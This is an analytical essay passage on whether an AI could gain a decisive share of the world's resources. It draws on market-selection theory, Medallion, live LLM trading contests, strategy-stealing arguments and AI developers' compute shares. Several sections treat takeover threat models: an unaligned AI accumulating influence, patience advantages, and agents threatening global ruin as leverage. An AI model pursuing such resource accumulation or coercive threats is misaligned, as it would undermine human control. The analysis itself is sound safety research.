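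By contrast, the pair's 1992 article directly compared rules for saving and betting. There, a rational trader could lose everything to someone using a rule that no rational person would choose, if that rule made wealth grow faster.

The bounded-endowment condition poorly describes an economy that keeps growing, which is the case that matters for the dispute over AI. Blume and Easley's survey shows that in a growing economy, the survival index gains a term that depends on how quickly a trader's desire for more consumption fades. Suppose total output grows by 3% a round, and two traders have the same beliefs and the same discount factor. The first has logarithmic utility. The second's utility rises with the square root of consumption, so extra goods lose their value more slowly. If the second trader starts out consuming 0.1% of total output, they will consume half of it after about 257 rounds,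 because they are more willing to postpone consumption until the economy is larger. An agent whose appetite for resources never fades would have this kind of advantage, even if it knew nothing that others don't.

Selection can also fail if markets are incomplete. In one of the survey's examples, two traders save by buying the only asset available, which always doubles their money. One knows this, and the other always expects it to triple. The optimist saves more as a result. The realist's share of their joint wealth falls from a half at date 1 to about 2.5% at date 10, and keeps falling. The realist would like to bet against the optimist's forecast, but no asset makes that possible. In a similar example with enough assets to make the bet, the optimist's share disappears instead.

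Blume and Easley's example is contrived, as they say, but real markets are incomplete. Nobody can buy insurance against most of the ways the next fifty years might go. The survey also cites Emanuela Sciubba's finding that uninformed traders survive too in a market like Grossman and Stiglitz's, where information costs money. In theory, then, better forecasting reliably leads to dominance only under conditions that the real economy doesn't meet.

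### Medallion and the limits of an edge

In the coin-toss model, traders can bet all their wealth on their beliefs, but a trader's edge still shrinks as they get richer, because the price of a ticket is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. When the informed trader in the first row has 0.1% of the wealth, heads costs almost exactly 0.50, and their share grows at an average log rate of about 0.02 per round. By the time they have half the wealth, heads costs 0.55 and their share grows at only 0.005. In real markets the edge shrinks much sooner, because most mispricings are small and few people are on the wrong side of each.

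Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, has the best-known record of a lasting edge. The firm uses computers to find statistical patterns in prices. In *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, Cornell (2020) calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018 before fees, a compound return of 63.3% a year. The fund had no losing year before fees, and its returns tended to move against the stock market, so they were not a reward for bearing market risk. Cornell found no adequate explanation consistent with efficient markets.

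An investor whose wealth grew by 63.3% a year while everyone else's grew by 7% would have gone from 0.1% of the total to half in about 16 years. Medallion had roughly $20 million in 1988, and at that rate it would have held about $80 trillion by the end of 2018, more than all the world's listed shares were worth. It actually held about $10 billion. Renaissance paid out profits instead of letting them accumulate in the fund, stopped taking new outside money in 1993, and had bought out the remaining outside investors by 2005.

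The firm kept the fund small because its trades moved prices. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of Renaissance, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Robert Mercer, one of the firm's leaders, told a friend that it was right on about 50.75% of its trades. In the coin-toss model, a trader with that edge over someone who thinks the coin is fair would need about 61,000 bets to go from 0.1% to half of total wealth. At a thousand bets a day, made one after another, this would take about two months. The limit on such a fund is therefore how much money each bet can absorb.

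A simple calculation shows how tight this limit can be. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, simulates the effect of an order on the price with a formula in which the cost per dollar is the stock's daily volatility $\sigma$ times the square root of the order's share of daily trading. If a trader expects to gain a fraction $e$ on each dollar, buying $Q$ dollars of a stock with daily trading of $V$ earns

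$$Q\left(e-\sigma\sqrt{Q/V}\right).$$

If a stock has 2% daily volatility, $1 billion of daily trading and an expected gain of 0.1%, the most profitable order is about $1.1 million and earns about $370. At $2.5 million, the cost of moving the price uses up the entire gain. A fund with a thousand times as much money could not earn more from this trade. A better forecast that doubled the expected gain would make the best order four times as large and the profit eight times as large, but the profit would still be limited.

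Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, offer weak evidence of the same pattern. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tests whether trading on poll-based forecasts could have made money on Kalshi, an American exchange. No poll-based model would have profited in the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million. One model clearly beat the market in contracts on individual House districts, but these were six days old and accounted for less than a thousandth of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts. The House sample is also too small to rule out luck.

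In 2005 Renaissance opened a fund for outside investors that held shares for longer than Medallion did and could therefore be much larger. In 2020, according to the magazine Institutional Investor, Medallion gained 76% while that fund lost about a fifth of its value. One year proves little, but the firm evidently could not apply Medallion's edge to unlimited capital.

When the fund cannot grow, its edge produces a steady income instead of compounding. At 63.3%, $10 billion earns about $6.3 billion a year, and the owners have to invest the profits elsewhere. Zuckerman puts Medallion's total trading gains up to 2018 at more than $100 billion. That might be enough for a party that needed only one expensive thing to prevail, but it is a tiny share of world wealth, and anyone who invests it in ordinary assets earns the same return as everybody else.

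### Whether AI agents can beat the market

Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at short-term tasks such as choosing stocks to hold for a week. Since 2025, companies and researchers have tested this by letting large language models trade in live markets. None of the public results clearly shows returns beyond what luck or ordinary market exposure could explain.

The start-up Nof1 ran AI trading contests called Alpha Arena, first in cryptocurrencies (ForkLog, *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*) and later in US technology stocks (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had models make simulated trades at live prices in US stocks and on the prediction market Polymarket. *Prediction Arena* (2026) used real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) covers a contest mainly in currencies. *What LLM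 Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test by number of agents. It recorded how thousands of agents traded their users' money in memecoins, cryptocurrencies that start as jokes.

| Test | Source | Agents | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | ForkLog | 6 models with $10,000 each | About two weeks, to 3 November 2025 | 2 of 6 made money; 30% lost overall |
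| Alpha Arena, US technology stocks | ThinkAdvisor | 8 models in 4 contests, $10,000 per contest | Two weeks | 6 of 32 results profitable; about a third lost overall |
| LiveTradeBench, US stocks | Yu and colleagues | 21 models, simulated trades | 50 trading days, August to October 2025 | Gains of 1.8% to 6.3%, average 3.6% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | Yu and colleagues | The same 21 models | The same period | 4 of 21 made money; average loss 22% |
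| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | *Prediction Arena* | First group of models, real money | 9 February to 9 March 2026 | Average loss 22.6% |
| Agentic Trader, mainly currencies | HKU Business School | 10 models with $100,000 each | Six weeks from April 2026 | From a 9.9% gain to a 15.1% loss |
| DX Terminal Pro, memecoins | Barton and colleagues | 3,505 accounts, all using one model | 21 days, February to March 2026 | 16.2% of accounts made money |

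The one row where every model made money has no market index for comparison. The S&P 500 rose by about 5% over those ten weeks, and only four of the 21 models returned more than 5%. Yu and colleagues show that the agents were not trading at random, because their Polymarket results got worse when they acted on out-of-date decisions. But an agent can respond to news without profiting from it, and in stocks the delay made almost no difference.

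Every contest has a winner, so coming first is weak evidence that a model invests well. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen won both the cryptocurrency contest, gaining 22%, and the currency contest, but two other Qwen models lost more than half their money on Polymarket in Yu and colleagues' test. The groups of models in *Prediction Arena* that lost 22.6% on Kalshi lost only 1.1% on Polymarket over the same month. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model did so in only two.

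Fees explain part of the losses. In the memecoin test, each trade cost 2.3%, which would make most strategies unprofitable. But a second group of agents that Barton and colleagues followed would have lost money even without fees. Most of these agents traded simulated money in cryptocurrency derivatives between June and August 2026. Over one week, 15% of the agents' accounts made money, compared with 53% in a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. The agents typically borrowed to multiply their bets fivefold, however volatile the market was.

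Wang's study is the most careful of these tests. It is a backtest, in which agents trade through a past period, so each trial can be repeated. Six small and mid-size models from four vendors traded 56 large US stocks through the 2020 crash, the 2022 bear market and most of 2026, in 91 runs. The agents made new decisions every fifth trading day. Wang split each run's return into the part that came from holding the market or particular types of stock and the remainder, called alpha.

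No run had a statistically significant alpha. Average alpha across all runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval (−4.7% to 0.1%) that only just included zero. When Wang replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same sector, the agents' actual decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. Removing the news headlines given to two of the models, or replacing them with headlines about the wrong companies, made no measurable difference to those models' returns. In 2026, a simple rule that follows price trends returned 19.0%, while the market returned 12.1% and the best model averaged 8.1%.

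Wang also shows how easily a test can produce a false edge. One rule bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. It appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when he matched them by the minute of publication. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed. A model's memory of its training data can also distort a test. Without seeing any data, one model guessed how individual stocks had moved in 2022 with a rank correlation of 0.69, which fell to 0.25 for the period after its training data ended. Since all six models may remember 2020 and 2022, their failure to profit in those years is, if anything, more striking.

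These tests are much better at ruling out a large edge than a small one. In Wang's study, the alpha of a single one-year run has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an edge of 50 points a year would be obvious. If everyone else's wealth grew by 7% a year, an edge that large would raise a party's share of total wealth from 0.1% to half in about 18 years. An edge of 5 points would take about eight years to show up clearly in a single run. The live contests are shorter and even less able to detect a small edge, although they avoid the memory problem.

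A few results look better. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, when the S&P 500 fund SPY gained 14.4%. But the account also fell further from its peak, and it ran on fixed fallback rules, so its gain is little evidence about the language models in the system. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a Tsinghua University test on Chinese shares in which the best model gained 85.3%, against 36.9% for the index, while another lost 24.2%. Wang, citing what appears to be the same test, says most of the models' earnings came from market and style exposure.

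The strongest counterexample is a study by Steven Edwards, summarised in QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026). In the study, 100 simulated investor personalities chose a portfolio that earned a statistically significant alpha of 9.65% a year after the model's training data ended. QuantPedia attributes this to heavy holdings of large technology companies while enthusiasm for AI was driving up their prices. That seems the likelier explanation, because the personalities barely differed. A single request with no personality produced 92% of the same portfolio.

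Agents that share a model tend to form the same opinions and bid up the same assets, which makes it harder to get ahead with a model that others can also use. In the memecoin test, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour, and their portfolios became more alike over the three weeks. In the coin-toss model, such agents would be traders with identical beliefs.

It is less clear how a better model would perform. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between users' ratings of a model's general ability and its stock returns. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations with three leading models and could not distinguish the quality of their decisions, although one model cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest. But models in the public contests have little of what a good hedge fund has, such as private data and fast execution.

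AI may also be more useful for proposing strategies than for trading directly, but the evidence is mixed. In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang (2026) had a language model suggest trading rules and used fixed code to evaluate them. One rule passed two rounds of testing with an exceptional Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by volatility) near 3, but scored 0.26 on data Zhang had held back for a single final test. Most of the other ideas also failed, though two results passed the tests set for them in advance.

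The public record may also understate how well AI trading bots perform. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge, but that the public would not hear about a successful one for some time. Its owner would do better to trade on it quietly, as Renaissance did with Medallion, and would then face the same limit on how much money could be invested profitably.

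## Copying a rival's strategy in a symmetric game

Two investors with the same beliefs and the same savings rate never gain on each other. Some AI safety researchers argue more generally that anyone who fears a rival's strategy can use a similar one. They call this argument strategy stealing, a name borrowed from a proof about board games.

### Strategy stealing in board games

In Hex, two players take turns colouring hexagons on a board. Red tries to connect the top to the bottom and Blue the left to the right, and exactly one of them always succeeds. John Nash proved in 1952 that the first player can always win. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) sketches his proof. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could colour any hexagon, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. An extra hexagon never hurts,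 so the first player would win too. They cannot both win, so the second player has no such strategy, and since Hex has no draws, the first player must have one.

The player who moves first wins every well-played game, even though both players have matching goals and the same moves available. The proof of this assumes that an extra move never hurts, which is false in chess, where a player sometimes loses only because they have to move.

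Such a proof does not show what the winning strategy is, as the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* points out. For a broad class of games that includes Hex, Bodwin and Grossman proved that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, though particular games in the class can be easy.

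### From board games to resources

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that an unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1%. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with the same resources has a similar strategy that gains about as much influence. The humans could then divide into 99 groups, each doing as well as the AI, and together expect 99% of the influence. He wants this influence to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

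*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives a financial analogy. A hedge fund with $1 million accidentally hands $100,000 to a competitor and worries that the competitor will grow faster. It can split the remaining $900,000 into nine funds that each trade the way the competitor does. None should expect to do worse than the competitor, so the nine together should keep 90% of the money.

This is close to the open-to-all argument, and Christiano finds it most plausible for gathering resources. He writes that an AI working for people can do exactly what an unaligned AI does, except that the money goes into a different account. He thinks the assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to reason with, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the most important to be that people may be unable to build capable AI that pursues their goals. Most of the others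 could matter even between competitors with equally good AI.

### Taylor's result for coalitions

Christiano took the argument about 99 groups from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of $n$ players chooses an action $a_i$, and player $i$ receives a share $s_i$ that also depends on some unknown fact $x$ about the world. No share is negative, and

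$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)=1.$$

The game is symmetric if swapping the players' actions swaps their shares. Taylor proves that, for any whole number $k$ above 1, a coalition of at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players can secure at least $(k-1)/k$ of the expected shares, whatever $x$ is. The coalition must know the other players' policies, meaning the probabilities with which they choose each action.

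To prove this for three players, suppose players 1 and 2 form a coalition against player 3, who chooses actions at random with certain probabilities. If players 1 and 2 each choose independently with the same probabilities, all three players are in identical positions. Each player then expects a third, so the coalition expects two-thirds.

Suppose three prospectors each dig in either the north or the south. All the gold is in one of the two places, and those who dig there split it equally. If nobody digs there, all three share it equally. The third prospector digs in the north, and the other two are partners.

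| Where the partners dig | Their share if the gold is in the north | Their share if it is in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the north, copying player 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One in each place | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both in the south | 0 | 1 |

Copying guarantees the partners two-thirds even if they know nothing about where the gold is, so it requires very little prediction. But it isn't always the best choice, and a good forecast still helps. For example, if the gold is equally likely to be in either place, the partners can expect three-quarters on average by splitting up.

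The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition can get less than its proportional share. With 60% of the players, it is guaranteed only half the total. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no better guarantee is possible. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and everyone who chose the more common colour pays a dollar into a pot that the others split. Two partners who choose different colours always make money between them, 50 cents if the other three split two and one, and $3 if all three choose the same colour. After converting these payoffs to shares of a fixed total, the three get at most half.

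Taylor also shows that a majority can sometimes take nearly everything. Suppose three players each name a number from 1 to 100, and those who name the most common number split the prize. If two of them secretly agree on a random number, the third has an expected share of 1/300. The decisive share in this game is just over half of the players, so symmetry does not protect minorities. The partners must keep their number secret, however, and Taylor notes that a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. The copying strategy avoids this problem by splitting the majority into groups that need no more coordination than the minority has.

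### Power among several players

The theorem by Stavrianos on constant-sum games concerns what each player could achieve, as opposed to what a coalition can guarantee. In his set-up, each player has a randomly drawn goal $t_i$, and all players choose their actions simultaneously. If $\sigma$ describes how everyone plays, then

$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right],$$

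where $f_i$ is the reward player $i$ expects from action $a_i$, given how the others play. In a constant-sum game, total POWER is never below the fixed total of the rewards, and it equals that total only at a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the three prospectors want only gold, which is equally likely to be in the north or the south. If all three dig in the north, each could raise their expected share to a half by moving south alone, so their POWER adds up to 3/2. If two dig in the north and one in the south, they expect 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Nobody can do better by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the total falls to 1. The total would also be 1 at any other equilibrium, so if one player had higher POWER there, someone else would have lower POWER.

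Although the game is symmetric, the prospector in the south expects a half, while the two in the north expect a quarter each. If one of those two moved south, they would together expect three-quarters, which is more than the two-thirds that Taylor's theorem guarantees them. But the one who moved would still expect only a quarter, so would gain nothing unless the other shared the proceeds. A majority that cannot act together may therefore get less than the theorem guarantees.

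The theorem also concerns rewards, so it covers physical resources only when the players' goals conflict over them. If one player wants land and another wants computing power, a trade can give both more of what they want. A contest over computing power is also not constant-sum if each party only wants enough for its own projects. Stavrianos suspects that if all players have identical goals, their total POWER equals the sum of what each could get in the best case.

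### When the total is not fixed

Christiano thinks the long-run contest is close to constant-sum. He argues that the resources available in the far future depend mainly on distant stars, and that present decisions can change the date of space settlement by only decades, which is a short time on an astronomical scale. On this view, what people do now mostly affects who gets the resources, unless they cause extinction.

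Wei Dai, who challenged Christiano's assumption in a long exchange below his essay, has since devised a two-player game in which a rival's willingness to risk ruin breaks the argument. At most one player can win, with these payoffs:

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player A would like to win but would be fairly content if B did, whereas B cares only about winning. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing gives B a 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

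Working backwards from the second turn gives the solution. On that turn, B would press, because pressing has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, compared with 1.5 for passing and 0 for surrendering. On the first turn, A also expects 1.8 from pressing. If A passes, B will press, which gives A an expected 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Surrendering gives A 2, so A surrenders and B wins without pressing the button, even though both players had the same moves and the same odds.

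A's chance of winning is zero whichever side goes first. If B goes first, B presses the button immediately, because pressing is worth 1.8 to B and waiting only 1.5. If B waited, A would pass on the second turn, since even odds of winning are worth 2.5 to A. A can press the button too, but the threat is less credible coming from A because A has more to lose from mutual ruin.

Christiano discusses cases like this in his essay. In one of his examples, agents with 1% of the influence threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% cannot copy the threat. He is unsure how serious this is but can imagine it mattering a great deal. He worries less about parties that are merely reckless, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. That reasoning doesn't fully address the button game, in which B gains from being willing to take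 a risk without ever having to take it.

The argument can still hold when the total changes. In another of Wei Dai's models, two players each own half of a galaxy and burn some of it to compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to what they burned. Each does best by burning half of what it owns. Both end up with 0.75 galaxies instead of the 1 they would have had by agreeing to split the second galaxy evenly, but neither gets ahead of the other.

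The result changes if the players start with unequal holdings. If A owns 10% of the first galaxy and B owns 90%, A does best by burning everything it has, while B does best by burning about 0.22 galaxies. B ends up with about 1.37 galaxies and A with 0.32, so A's share rises from 10% to nearly 19%. B could keep its 90% share by copying A and burning everything, but then it would have only 0.9 galaxies. A party that cares more about the amount it holds than about its share may therefore choose not to copy.

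### When the players differ

Taylor's theorem is about the number of players, and Christiano applies it to amounts of resources. This works only if someone who holds 99% of the resources can divide them into 99 holdings that are each as useful as the rival's. Real holdings differ in location, age and kind. Taylor mentions this problem. The best way to gather resources depends on where an agent is, so a copier needs the rival's general method for turning its circumstances into a plan, and it is not obvious how to extract that method from the rival's behaviour. If a firm can profit from a site only because it owns the factory next door, nobody else can copy its strategy. Increasing returns also break the symmetry, because one large holding then grows faster than several small ones of the same total size.

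The players may also differ in patience. In Christiano's example, an AI has 1% of resources and spends all of them on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI would end up with about 9% of the long-run influence. He describes this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might recover by taxing savers. The advantage is one-time if people set aside a tenth of their wealth once and let it grow untouched. But if they consume a larger fraction of their wealth each year than the AI does, the gap keeps widening.

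An AI with a single clear goal may also use its resources more efficiently than 99 groups of people who disagree. Christiano expects this to be a modest problem, because people could pool their resources and share the proceeds, or hold lotteries that concentrate influence among a few people. He does not claim that these arrangements would be perfectly efficient, and any lasting loss of efficiency would lower the majority's growth rate.

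### Knowing a strategy and being able to carry it out

Wei Dai objected that an AI might follow a plan that people could not observe or understand, and so could not copy. Christiano replied that people's own AI would not literally copy the plan but would use whatever procedure the rival had used to find it. Wei Dai suggested that "strategy matching" would be a better name for this.

Christiano's version requires less knowledge of a rival's strategy than Taylor's theorem, but more ability to work out a good strategy. Two players who know the rules of a symmetric constant-sum game often do not need to see each other's strategies. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, in any such game with finitely many strategies, each player has a randomised strategy that guarantees an expected half of the total. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each option at random with equal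 probability. But working out the equivalent for a complicated game may be impossible in practice, as with the winning moves in Hex-like games. Seeing what a successful rival does is then a useful substitute for the calculation.

A player who sees a rival's strategy may still be unable to copy it. Wei Dai gives the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. Even beginners know to put their pieces on good squares, but few players can do it well. A person may see that the AI is winning because it keeps getting its pieces onto better squares, but cannot do the same without handing every move over to another AI.

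The argument that a strategy open to everyone can't give one AI a decisive advantage assumes that rivals know enough to copy it. With a strategy like "buy computing power cheaply and use it well", rivals know the general plan but may lack the knowledge behind the many decisions needed to carry it out. The argument is much stronger between competitors with equally capable AI, because they could make those decisions equally well.

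### Copying one move late

Taylor's players choose their actions at the same time, whereas a real competitor usually has to see a strategy work before copying it. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, studied how much this delay disadvantages the imitator. They got the idea from an experiment in which people played a Cournot duopoly against computers that followed various learning rules. On average, people easily beat every rule except one, which copied whichever player had earned more in the previous round.

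Duersch and colleagues then pitted this rule against the toughest opponent they could define, one that is infinitely patient, never makes mistakes, knows exactly what the imitator will do and cares only about its lead. In many two-player symmetric games, even this opponent's total lead never exceeds the largest gap possible in a single round, however long they play. Their example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. An opponent who drives straight at an imitator who swerves gains a lead of 3. From then on both drive straight and get nothing, so the lead stays at 3.

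The imitator can lose without limit if the game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. If the imitator starts with rock, the opponent can win every round by playing paper, then scissors, then rock, and so on. Duersch and colleagues prove that, in games with finitely many actions, such cycles are the only way to exploit an imitator indefinitely. A contest in which each new weapon defeats the last could have this form. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) extends the imitation rule to more than two players by having each player copy whoever did best.

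Duersch and colleagues find that the imitator loses at most one round's margin in a group of games that includes arms races, but their model of an arms race is narrow. They assume that a country's military benefit is a concave function of its lead in arms, and that one side's benefit is the other's loss. Together, these assumptions make the benefit exactly proportional to the lead. The result therefore doesn't apply to a race in which a large enough lead lets one side disarm the other.

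The players also face the same game in every round, so a lead in one round gives no advantage in the next. Resources, by contrast, carry over. If a rival finds a method that makes its holdings grow 50 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and the others take a year to copy it, the rival's share of the total rises from 1% to about 1.6%, or from 10% to about 15.5%, and then stays there. A delay of this length matters little unless the new share is large enough to be decisive.

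However, copying is useless if the first successful move ends the contest. In the button game, suppose A cared as little about B winning as B does about A winning. The player who moved first would press the button and win 60% of the time, and the other would never win. Christiano notes that a large majority need not rely on copying, because it can stop a minority from doing something harmful. To do that, the majority has to discover the plan before the minority carries it out.

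## AI developers buying computing power

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have all followed the same strategy, which requires little prediction. They raise money, buy or rent computing power, train larger models, sell access to them and then raise more money. The strategy is widely known, and each company can watch the others carry it out. If a strategy open to everyone gives no one an advantage over the others, these companies should all have grown enormously while their ranking stayed the same.

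### Shares of computing power

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, measures developers' computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same total peak speed. The estimates below, for the end of 2025, come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
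|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The shares are based on an assumed worldwide total of running chips equivalent to 16 million H100s, the reference figure in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That figure is based on a three-month delay between a chip's sale and its first use. If the delay was six months, the total was closer to 12 million and every share is a third higher.

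OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later, and about 17 times the 2023 figure by the end of 2025. Most of that growth only matched growth elsewhere. In 2025 OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold while the world's stock roughly tripled. A threefold rise would have kept OpenAI's share constant, and the remaining factor of 1.5 raised it from about 7% of the world total to 11%.

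This gain did not have to come from the other leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, and other uses.

The most important change in 2026 was that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, appears to have closed much of its spending gap with OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. On those figures, Anthropic's third-quarter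 spending was roughly 80% of OpenAI's, or somewhat less if OpenAI's spending rose during the year. Some outside analysts expected the two to end 2026 with about the same data centre capacity, 5 to 6 gigawatts each.

Neither company owns much of this hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. By the share formula, the continuous growth rate of their holdings was about 21 percentage points a year higher than everyone else's. Google alone holds around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself. A developer that rents has a less secure share than one that owns, because its provider may raise the price or find a better use for the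 chips.

### Why the same strategy paid unequally

Anthropic gained on OpenAI because customers wanted its products, especially for writing software. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That revenue, and the investment it attracted, paid for more chips. Increasing returns cannot explain why Anthropic grew faster, because it was the smaller company.

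xAI's experience is the best evidence that gathering computing power is not enough for a decisive advantage. It built one of the largest data centres in the world, Colossus 1 in Memphis, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of it, along with part of a second site, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. This looks like a case of private value, because the chips were evidently worth more to Anthropic, which had customers waiting, than to xAI. Similarly, Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but it was still trying to catch up with the leading models.

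Competition also raised the price of computing power, as Barney's theory of resource markets predicts. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Part of the gain from the strategy therefore went to the chips' owners.

Anthropic's rapid growth was expensive. Citing the company's filing for its stock market listing, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third. Revenue was $17 billion, but Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its growth had slowed.

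The same filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, about 13 times the company's annualised revenue. Buying a few more chips requires little prediction, but commitments this large depend on a forecast of demand, and a developer whose forecast is wrong could lose its position. Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range planning therefore apply to this strategy once a company pursues it on a large enough scale.

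### How long a lead in capability lasts

OpenAI's longest lead followed its release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Google and Anthropic took about a year to produce models that roughly matched it. No later public lead has clearly lasted as long.

The best measurements of how far ahead the leaders are compare their models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days before each major open-weight model's release a public proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common index. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

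Estimates of how far behind open models are vary with what they measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks models can complete, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers computer security. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | Comparison | Open-weight lag |
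|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model, same date | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average on its general index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Task length, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Computer security, November 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
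| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight developers tune their models to well-known tests, so the shorter estimates probably understate the lag. Those estimates also exclude unreleased models, and Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached these scores earlier with such models.

A single four-month lead adds little to a developer's share of computing power. If the lead let the developer's computing power grow at a rate of fourfold a year while everyone else's grew threefold, an 11% share would rise to about 12% over those four months. But the leaders keep releasing better models before the others catch up, so their lead can bring in extra revenue every year, even though rivals copy each advance. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up"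 because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

The same lag also leaves a rival further behind when progress speeds up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier. At that pace, a rival four months behind is missing progress that would have taken eight months a year earlier.

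### Better methods and who knows them

Meta's position suggests that computing power does not determine capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has argued that computing power matters less than outsiders assume. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

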